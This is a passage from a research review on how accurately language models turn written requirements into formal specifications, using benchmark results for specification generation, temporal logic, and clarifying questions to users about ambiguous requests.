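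Counting systems does not give a better estimate. One of the three had a disputed omission in its main specification. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of systems with such an omission would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. They were academic prototypes built by experts in verification, not a random sample.

The libraries that Claude verified add little on this point. Their specifications mostly do not cover what each library is for, so even an excellent record would not show that people can specify functions correctly. The Erdős problems attracted attention because an AI system had solved them, so they are more likely to include unusually easy statements.

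Under Myers's proposal, the total number of statements would at least be known, so an error rate could be calculated. It would still miss many errors, because an AI system exposes a wrong statement only by proving or disproving it. A mistranslation that left the problem just as hard, or made it harder, would go undetected. A better way to estimate the rate would be to pick formal statements at random and ask specialists who had not written them to compare each one with its source. For software, the specialists would also have to ask the people who wanted the system, since whoever wrote the source may have left something out, as Erdős apparently did.

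## How accurately language models turn written requirements into formal specifications

Researchers can measure how often language models mistranslate written requirements into formal specifications, although verified systems and Erdős problems could not provide an error rate for formal statements in general. They give a model requirements for which they already have formal answers and count how often its formulas match those answers. This score does not measure whether the written requirements express what stakeholders want.

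### The usual pipeline

Few systems rely on a model's first answer. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, describe a typical pipeline called Monty, which turns sentences about Java methods into formulas that a computer can check:

1. A language model writes five candidate formulas.
2. A compiler rejects any that are not well formed.
3. A testing tool runs the Java method on automatically generated inputs and records whether each candidate holds. Other systems try to prove the candidate instead.
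4. A model translates each candidate back into English.
5. A model compares this description with the original sentence, clause by clause, and scores their agreement from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight such scores and drops candidates below 0.6.

A candidate that fails in step 3 may still be a faithful translation, because the method may be wrong. Monty therefore keeps the best candidate that passes and the best one that fails. If both exist, it shows the user a case where they differ.

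One example concerns a method that inserts an element into a list. The requirement is that after an insertion at a valid position, the new element is at that position. Four of the five candidates were:

| Fault in the candidate | Compiles | Passes the tests | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 1.000 |
| Crashes if the new element is "null" (no object) | Yes | No | 1.000 |
| Leaves out insertion at the end of the list | Yes | No | 0.525 |
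| One bracket too many | No | – | 1.000 |

Back-translation gave full marks to two faulty candidates, which only the compiler and the tests exposed.

Benchmarks finally compare the model's specification with a reference answer, and this step can also go wrong. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 Lean tasks in *Beyond Type-checking*. For a function that adds two numbers, the model wrote that the result equals x + y, while the reference answer was result − x − y = 0. An automatic search found no proof that the two were equivalent, although simple algebra shows it. Faulty testing software can also make a model look worse than it is. On the tasks with usable tests, Nair and colleagues recorded 469 failures, but 357 came with explicit errors from the testing software.

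### Measuring a specification with tests

Tests can measure a specification's quality without a reference formula. In the method Lahiri describes, a specification is sound if it accepts all the known correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects.

GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists, which experts called "strong" although an empty list satisfies it, makes a good example. Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so that the correct output is [2, 3]. Both the original specification, with "⇒", and the corrected one, with "⇔", accept this output. We can then alter it in four ways:

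| Altered output | Original (⇒) | Corrected (⇔) |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Completeness** | **50%** | **100%** |

The score depends heavily on which alterations we choose. If we had only added elements, as in the first two rows, the faulty specification would also have scored 100 per cent. Lahiri says the alterations should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems. In the evaluation that exposed this fault, the automatic measures found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

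These tests can also miss a fault in the precondition, the part of a specification that defines which inputs the program must handle correctly. If the precondition is never true, every program satisfies the specification. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification by hand to demonstrate the problem. It accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. They do not know how often models make this mistake. A separate test of the precondition would catch this fault.

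Developers have also started to train models on such scores. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewards it for specifications that reject wrong outputs. This should discourage weak specifications, but a model could learn to write specifications that reject only the kinds of wrong output used in training.

Lahiri describes a 2024 result in which language models wrote postconditions, which are statements about a function's output, for large Java projects with known, real bugs. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. Missing the other bugs does not show that the postconditions were wrong, because a correct postcondition may have nothing to do with a particular bug.

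### What filtering adds

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, Monty raised precision (the share of returned answers that are right) from 75 to 91.6 per cent on the main dataset, and from 64 to 85 per cent on 39 tasks with human-written sentences. The table shows where these gains came from, and some of its counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last two models were tested on only 96 of the main tasks.

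| Model and dataset | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, main dataset | First answer | 312 | 104 | 0 |
| | Monty | 315 | 29 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, hand-written sentences | First answer | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| | Monty | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, part of the main dataset | First answer | 85 | 11 | 0 |
| | Monty | 87 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, part of the main dataset | First answer | 87 | 9 | 0 |
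| | Monty | 88 | 7 | 1 |

Monty gave the small model hardly any more right answers. It mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. This is still useful, because an engineer can formalize the missing requirements by hand but may never notice a wrong formula. Claude Opus 4.8 gained little, because it got 91 per cent right at the first attempt and the filter let most of its remaining errors through.

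The results also depend on a simulated user, a program that knew the reference answer and chose between the candidates when Monty had two left. This happened in only a few tasks, so it probably made little difference to the totals.

### Temporal logic

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six models on 15 requirements from real specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that were equivalent to a correct answer. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent right, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 with 75 per cent. GPT 5-mini came last with 63 per cent. Each model produced 75 formulas, so the top two differ by only one or two.

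The researchers had rated the requirements from easy to very hard, but their ratings predicted the results poorly. All six models were right every time on one "hard" requirement, which had a clear "retry until" structure. On a "medium" one, only 17 per cent of the formulas were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. It said that manual override is allowed except during two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer was

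□((auto ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → ○override)

This formula means that if automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, manual override is permitted in the next state. It does not restrict override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permits manual override satisfies it. The prohibition needs a separate formula, such as □((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override).

The models also did badly on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk, while the others may only listen. They got 27 per cent right, and often formalized only one half of the rule. Both requirements combine a permission with a prohibition, and a model can write a plausible formula that covers only part of either one.

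The most common fault in the wrong formulas was omitting part of the requirement (32 cases). Another 23 formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Such errors make a specification weak, and checking a correct program against it does not reveal them.

The models in this test could choose their own names for conditions such as "override", but an engineer usually needs formulas that use the system's existing signal names. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested this harder task with older models. GPT-4o got 8 per cent right without examples and 15 per cent with five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15 per cent, and a specialised system got 28 per cent. The general models often used names that did not match the list provided, or invented new ones. Current models may do much better, but GPT 5.2's 83 per cent does not show how they would perform with fixed names.

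### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

Many experiments give the model a correct program and ask for a specification that the program satisfies, but in practice, people want a specification because they do not know whether the program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They used 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. The models saw the contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. They had to write a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C, and a verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied it.

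For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. The researchers ran the specifications on test cases to find out why each proof had failed or succeeded:

| Specification for a wrong program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the text, rejects the program | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but rejects the program | 156 | 103 | 109 |
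| Copies the program's error and accepts it | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak, so accepts the program | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not well formed | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| **Total** | **903** | **903** | **903** |

About a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification known to be faithful. This probably understates GPT-5.5's performance, because the model wrote complicated specifications that the automatic method often could not classify. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 of GPT-5.5's specifications faithful, while the automatic method found only 7. The models also had only one attempt, with reasoning mode off.

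The verifier accepted a wrong program in 185 of the 2,709 cases, or 7 per cent. In 111 of these, the specification had copied the program's error, and in the other 74 it was too weak. Checking only for weak specifications would therefore miss more than half of these cases.

For the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification more often when the model was given only the code (37 per cent) than when it was also given the text (25 per cent). In one problem, the task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure, and the text describes how each figure grows from the one before. The program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, the model copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. Given the text as well, it wrote a step-by-step definition that was closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not prove that the program matched it.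 A team that judges specifications by how often the proof succeeds would prefer the copied one, even though a specification copied from the program cannot expose an error in it.

Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and wrong programs) was 91 per cent. They report 26 per cent for the formal method, which is worse than guessing. But that figure counts the rejection of a wrong program as a success only if the specification was faithful. By the verifier's verdict alone, the formal method accepted 25 per cent of the correct programs and 4 per cent of the wrong ones in the full set, a balanced accuracy of about 61 per cent. So GPT-5.5 usually understood the requirement well enough to recognise a violation,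 but often could not write a specification that the verifier could use.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Models with better tools and more time do much better. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three coding agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. An agent has to write a specification and then prove that it is equivalent to the benchmark's hidden reference. Over several runs with different instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 67 problems (42 per cent), but its specifications were valid readings of the text for 159 (99 per cent).

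Most of the difference came from faults in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. The 99 per cent figure is less certain because the agent itself judged whether its specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected its reasoning.

Nair and colleagues discuss one of CLEVER's faulty references, for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. It amounts to this:

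a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h))

The first arrow covers the whole formula, so the formula restricts the result only when the base is zero. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, a program could return 999. The author presumably meant to write two separate rules:

(a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h)

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the area is ah/2 whenever a and h are not negative. This follows the text but does not match the reference.

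Of the 80 faulty references, 48 had technical errors, such as misplaced brackets or "and" in place of "if … then". Another 21 were based on a misreading of the text. Proof did not reliably expose the faults, since Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references and GPT-5.4 did so against 33.

For another 13 problems, the reference specification was sound, but none of Claude's specifications matched it because the text allowed more than one reasonable reading. Claude's specifications differed from the reference mostly on unusual inputs. A benchmark that accepts only one answer counts the other readings as errors, although they may be no worse.

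There is less evidence about accuracy in Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Lahiri notes that work on such tools has mainly tried to make verification succeed for existing programs. VeriStruct, for example, verified nearly all the functions in 11 Verus modules, but this does not measure how well the specifications matched anyone's intent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a Dafny program may pass against a specification that is too weak, and that a correct program with a correct specification may fail because the verifier needs more hints.

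The tasks are also small. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), the descriptions in Dafny benchmarks rarely exceed 50 words. A model that scores well on such tasks may still fail on an engineering document hundreds of pages long.

### Requirements from engineering projects

Engineering documents pose an additional problem, because someone first has to find the requirements in them. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tested this in April 2026 with descriptions of three robot systems: one that delivers coffee, one that carries things for a user and one that works in a factory. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro for three stages:

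| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the requirements from the description | Missed 28 of 71 |
| Decide which requirements the verification tool can handle | 63 of 71 right |
| Translate those requirements into 72 formal queries | 69 well formed, 56 judged right |

In the first stage, the model usually captured the normal sequence of actions but often left out related conditions, such as detecting a failure, making sure a task finishes or preventing an endless loop. For the robot that carries things, it omitted battery charge and human fatigue, which it had included for the other two systems. It also added plausible rules that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance, and sometimes split a simple transport task into many small movements.

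Only 25 of the 72 queries matched the reference exactly. A language model judge accepted 31 more as equivalent, which raised the score from 34.7 to 77.8 per cent. Some of the 31 were obvious rearrangements, such as "B and A" for "A and B". Others needed more judgement, as when one query checked the robot's position and the other checked whether its navigation task had finished. In the factory scenario, the judge accepted all 25 of the well-formed queries that did not match exactly. These judgements may be right, but Tagliaferro and colleagues report no human check of them.

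Each stage started from a correct, hand-made input, so mistakes could not carry over from one stage to the next. If the stages failed independently, about 44 per cent (0.61 × 0.94 × 0.78) of the requirements that the tool can handle would come through all three stages correctly. This estimate is rough because it counts partly captured requirements as found and because one requirement can produce several queries.

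Few results from industry have been published. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that an earlier system, Req2Spec, formalized 71 per cent of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch. It also cites a study of smart electricity grids in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored between 79 and 94 per cent on a combined measure of precision and recall. The paper lists the lack of datasets with agreed correct answers among the main obstacles. Such datasets are rare because companies seldom publish their requirements, and someone would have to formalize them by hand.

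### When one model writes and checks

A proof checks a program against a specification, so it can reveal a misunderstanding only if the two differ. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 requirements when writing programs and 100 when writing specifications. If the errors were independent, it would misread only about 10 requirements both times, and some of those proofs would still fail because the two misreadings differed. But if the model writes both the program and the specification from the same misreading, all 100 wrong programs can pass. Back-translation doesn't help if the model repeats the misreading when it describes its formula.

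None of these studies measured how often a model's errors in the specification, the program and the back-translation coincide, but several results suggest that they often would. In the manual-override example, models from different companies made the same mistake with "if … then" in separate sessions. A second model, even one from another developer, is therefore not a fully independent checker.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a program can also influence the specification. They tried to prevent this by having the model work out the requirement from the text before it wrote a specification for the code. This alone had almost no effect, as the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 676 to 680 across the three models. Letting the models revise their work after feedback from the verifier and a model judge raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did not benefit.

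Monty's tests point to a similar bias. For 66 tasks, the researchers deliberately wrote false or misleading statements about the code and asked for them to be translated faithfully. Qwen2.5-Coder translated only 11 correctly at the first attempt, and filtering reduced this to 5. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali suggest that models are biased toward statements that look true of the program. This would be a serious weakness in a tool for finding bugs, which has to keep the user's statement even when the program violates it.

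They also measured how often back-translation scores a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Monty's method reached 0.659 with GPT-oss, which apparently both wrote and judged the candidates. Simply translating back and asking whether the two texts meant the same thing reached 0.610. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali describe other systems that use the idea more widely. Clover reconstructs code, documentation and formal annotations from one another and checks that they agree, and claimcheck translates verified Dafny statements back into English.

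Back-translation is weak partly because English leaves out details that matter in a formula. The list candidate that crashed on "null" was described accurately in English, but neither that description nor the original sentence mentioned "null". A tool that ran the formula exposed the fault because it did not depend on a model's reading of either text. Compilers and provers don't depend on a model's reading either, but they can only check the formula they receive.

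A flawed specification can pass an equivalence check when the reference is flawed too. In Sosso and colleagues' study, at least one agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference for five of the problems with faulty references or helper code. In some of these cases, the agent had made the same mistake as the benchmark's author. In others, no program could satisfy either specification, so the two were equivalent under CLEVER's rules. The agents were not shown the references, although CLEVER is public and may have been in some models' training data.

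### Why these benchmarks cannot reveal an omission

Suppose stakeholders want three properties, A, B and C, but the written requirements mention only A and B. If researchers write the reference answer from those requirements, it also contains only A and B. A model that formalizes these two gets full marks even though C is missing, and one that guesses C and adds it may lose marks.

The safe following distance in Tagliaferro and colleagues' test shows how this can happen. The rule counted as an invention because it was not in the description. Someone walking ahead of a heavy robot might well want that rule, but it might equally be unnecessary for a slow, light robot. The description and the reference are not enough to determine whether the rule is needed.

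The sentence with the safeguard never reached the software requirements for Mars Polar Lander. A model that translated those requirements perfectly would have produced a specification without the safeguard, and the benchmark would have recorded no error.

Monty's main dataset has the same limitation for a different reason. The researchers started with the formulas and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe them in English. The sentences should therefore contain everything in the reference answers, whereas a real requirement may leave out much of what its author had in mind. The contest problems in Wang and colleagues' study come with tests from outside the text, which could in principle expose omissions in it. But contest organisers try to state everything a programmer needs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements.

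A benchmark can detect omissions only if its reference comes from outside the written requirements. Researchers could ask the people who wanted the system what they needed, or have the model formalize an early requirements document and check the result against needs that emerged later, such as those in the defect records from spacecraft.

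## What happens when the request is ambiguous or incomplete, with and without questions to the user

A written request often leaves choices open, and a model that writes a program or a specification from it has to make them. It can choose without telling the user, list its choices for the user to check, or ask before it starts. To compare these options, researchers usually remove some details from a complete request and see whether the model recovers them. Most of these experiments ask for programs rather than formal specifications, but the model has to decide what "remove duplicates" means in either case.

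### When the model chooses by itself

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed details from 49 small programming problems and turned each detail into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote five programs for each shortened request. The models could see one test, which did not require the removed details. Over 92 per cent of their programs passed this test, but on average, 54.5 per cent of Sonnet's passing programs and 63.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test.

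One request was to return the unique elements in a list, with a hidden rule that they be sorted in ascending order. None of the passing programs sorted them. A request for the prime factors of a number had the same hidden rule, and all ten programs followed it, because the usual method finds the factors in ascending order anyway. Their success probably didn't reflect a better understanding of the user.

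Some of the hidden rules were impossible to guess. One request was to swap the case of each letter in a text, and the hidden rule was to reverse any text without letters ("1234" becomes "4321"). One person also decided what the imaginary developer wanted. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often models misread real users, but they show how little a passed test reveals about details that nobody wrote down.

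A model could at least report its choices. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists the assumptions behind generated code so that a developer can correct them. For a request to build a login system, the list might include storing passwords with the outdated MD5 method and keeping sessions only in memory.

Wu tested the tool on 180 tasks with a reference list of 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 on F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of listed assumptions that the tool found). For that score, an assumption counted as a match if it was of the right general kind, such as one about error handling. When the tool had to name the same decision as the reference, the score fell to 0.66.

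GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and people checked only the part covering 30 of the tasks, which left 109 verified assumptions. For the other 567, the score measures agreement with GPT-4o. The programs averaged only 11 lines, with about one assumption for every three lines. At that rate, a program of 10,000 lines would contain roughly 3,500 assumptions, more than any developer would read. A useful list would have to include only the few that matter to the user.

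### How often models ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of problems in real software projects, leaving out important details. They gave coding agents either the full or the shortened report and told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56 per cent of the shortened reports, Claude Haiku 3.5 on 3 per cent, and Qwen 3 Coder on none. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 asked on 82 per cent of the shortened reports and only 3 per cent of the full ones, while Qwen 3 Coder still never asked.

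These models are now old, but newer ones also miss many missing details. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems, an average of 1.65. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.7 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. In a later test on the same problems, GPT-5.5 asked about only 15 per cent of the missing details when left to decide for itself.

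Where two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8 per cent of cases. The same model found 27 per cent of details that were missing on their own, and finding each of two details independently at that rate would mean finding both about 7 per cent of the time (0.27²). So although Fang and colleagues describe the result as a sharp decline, a second gap doesn't seem to have made the model worse at finding each detail. By the same arithmetic, a model is very unlikely to find every gap in a long requirements document.

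Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Half the tasks were database queries and half were changes to large programs. The agents could question a simulated person who knew the missing details, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

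| Model | Task | Gaps asked about | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 61% | 91% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 59% | 89% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 23% | 86% | 17% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Program | 35% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Program | 36% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Program | 27% | 67% | 1% |
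| GPT-5.3-Codex | Program | 24% | 67% | 2% |

The drop from the fourth column to the fifth partly results from how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those that models almost never solved by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to Opus's 39 per cent on the database tasks. Real tasks may be less strict, since a program with one wrong detail can still be useful.

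Opus found most of the gaps in the request by working on the task. In the database task, it asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11 per cent when it could read the task alone. An analyst who interviews a customer before anyone has looked at the data would presumably have the same difficulty.

The software around a model also affects whether it asks the user questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents received incomplete instructions for operating software systems. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives it a tool for asking the user. When agents stopped without acting, they nearly always either asked a question or silently left the work undone, rather than refusing the task.

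Training also helps. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. It did so for 86 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. The low rates in these studies may therefore result more from how developers have trained models than from limits on what the models could learn to do.

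### Questions from programs that disagree

A tool can search for a useful question by having a model write several programs for the same request and looking for an input on which their outputs differ. Monty's final question about two competing formulas uses the same idea. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, shows the user an input with a proposed output, asks whether the output is right, and discards every program that contradicts the answer. The user only has to judge a concrete case, not read code.

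Lahiri's example is the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose a model has written these three programs, which we have made up to fit the example:

| Lists | Program 1: one copy of each shared element | Program 2: as many copies as both lists contain | Program 3: every copy in the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] | [2] | [2, 2] | [2, 2] |
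| [2, 2] and [2] | [2] | [2] | [2, 2] |

In Lahiri's dialogue, the tool asks whether the first pair of lists should give [2, 3]. The user says yes, which eliminates none of our three programs because they all give that result. The tool then asks whether the second pair should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which eliminates programs 2 and 3. If the user had said yes, that would have eliminated program 1 instead, and the third pair could have distinguished program 2 from program 3.

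Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the rule for choosing the next question. If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

The first test in the dialogue scores 0/3 = 0 and the second scores 1/2. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, because either answer removes half of them. With our three programs, TiCoder would skip the first test and ask about the second.

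The answer "no" rules out [2, 2] but doesn't specify the correct output. Program 1 remains a candidate because the user hasn't contradicted it, but the user might want something that none of the three programs does.

### The TiCoder experiment

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 people. The original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task came with a clear description and five programs, only one of which was correct. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that there was none.

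| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant, but the rise to 64 per cent was not. Both kinds of question reduced the reported mental load, and the differences in time could be due to chance.

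If the user answered correctly, three or four programs remained, so a random guess would have been right 25 to 33 per cent of the time instead of 20. That increase is too small to explain the result. The tests probably also showed people what to look for in the code.

The experiment favoured the method, because Fakhoury and colleagues picked tests they knew would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs. Participants also had a clear description of what the program should do. The result is good evidence that such questions help people judge code when they know what they want, but it doesn't show that the questions help people work out what they want.

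One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who was asked whether 0 was right said yes, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. TiCoder treats the user's answer as correct, so answering 3 eliminates the correct program. The yes-or-no version may look safer than it is, because the proposed output was correct. If the tool had proposed 3, some people might have approved it, as people often approved faulty specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment.

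### Why many questions are useless

Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, in which case a tool that asks about every disagreement will ask about something the request already settles. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) introduced a method that builds questions from disagreements between programs, and tested it with ten people, then with simulated users.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the question instead. One request in their earlier collection of problems was to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For the question of which is meant, their method, CONTRA, works as follows:

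1. A model writes two plausible answers: square the sum, or square only A.
2. It writes three programs for each answer.
3. The tool runs all six programs on the same inputs. With A = 2 and B = 3, programs for the first answer should give 25 and programs for the second should give 7.
4. The tool keeps the question if at least two of the three programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.

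A bug in a single program is unlikely to affect the outcome. The tool drops questions that make no difference to the output or that the request already answers. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with at most five questions per problem.

| Method | Questions that hit a deleted detail | Deleted details asked about |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides by itself | 42% | 19% |
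| A second agent reviews the decision | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA found twice as many of the missing details as a model working alone, without wasting a larger share of its questions. It still missed 62 per cent of them. Some of the "wasted" questions may have been sensible, because a question counted as useful only if it matched a detail the researchers had deleted.

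### Interviews with a simulated client

All these methods start from a fairly detailed request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a requirements interview. Its 100 tasks were based on software projects that clients had commissioned through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to build the software without further help.

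GPT-6 Astra analysed the messages between the real clients and freelancers to find out what each client had wanted. The reference therefore includes needs that came up only after the original request, so this benchmark can detect some omissions that one based on the request alone would miss. The reference cannot include needs that neither side mentioned.

Two of the nine models worked under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

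| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap between the first and last columns. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, passed 67 per cent of the tasks after asking questions. The "no questions" scores may exaggerate how badly an agent that asks nothing would serve a client, because some of the hidden details were about how to start the program and how to format its output. An automatic test fails if such a detail is wrong, but a client might not care.

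Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, in a separate session so that the quiz could not influence the software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers about 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, so an agent can ask the right question, get the right answer and still misunderstand it. Requirements that an agent got wrong in the quiz were also more likely to fail in its software.

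The comparison covers only models, so it doesn't show how a human freelancer would have done with the same client. Experiments with people offer only a loose comparison. The student analysts in Spoletini and colleagues' recordings raised 32 per cent of the ambiguities that anyone eventually noted, against CONTRA's 38 per cent, but the students' total grew as listeners found new ambiguities, while CONTRA's was a fixed list of deletions.

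In projects where requirements emerged after the initial request, messages between the real clients and freelancers show that an average of 69 per cent of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31 per cent came later, when a freelancer who had stopped asking might have missed them. The agents in this test had to finish all their questions before they started building.

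Models can also look for misunderstandings between people. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studies conversations in which participants wrongly believe they agree, including 116 cases from real meetings that the participants confirmed. For instance, two people might agree that a report should be "finished" by Friday when only one of them expects it to be proofread by then. Direct multiple-choice questions revealed more of these disagreements than a search for ambiguous phrases did, probably because many of them concern standards or background knowledge and don't show up in the wording.

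### When every candidate leaves out the same thing

Suppose the two lists in Lahiri's example contain the names of guests, and the user wants "Anna" and "anna" to count as the same person. All three programs treat them as different. Even if the tool generates a test with these two names, every program gives the same output, so the test scores 0 and the user never sees it. The user could answer every question correctly and still receive a program that treats "Anna" and "anna" as different people.

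DevIntent suggests that this is common when the programs come from the same model. For 45 of 47 problems, either all of Sonnet's passing programs met the hidden rules or none did, and the same was true of GPT-4.1 for 42 of 46 problems. Asking the same model for more programs would therefore rarely have produced one that met rules the others broke. It might sometimes have led to a useful question, though, because programs can break the same rule in different ways. For example, two programs that don't sort a list may return its elements in different orders.

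Comparing programs from several models doesn't always reveal a conflict in the request. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) planted a conflict between two rules in each of ten programming requests. In one of them, an online shop offers free shipping from $50, and adding items to a basket must never reduce the total charge. The rules cannot both hold, because a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. Three models detected this conflict and resolved it in three different ways, which a comparison of their programs could have revealed. In the other nine requests, all three models resolved the conflict the same way.

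No program could satisfy both rules, so every program broke at least one. Each program still passed the tests written by the model that wrote it, up to 745 of them, so those tests gave the user no sign of a problem.

Shashank's method searches formal rules for problems, so it doesn't need programs that disagree. Two models separately translate the request into rules, and a solver looks for an input for which no output satisfies all of them. This found nine of the ten conflicts before anyone had written a program. The method can also look for inputs for which the rules allow two different outputs, which would mean that the request doesn't settle the answer for those inputs.

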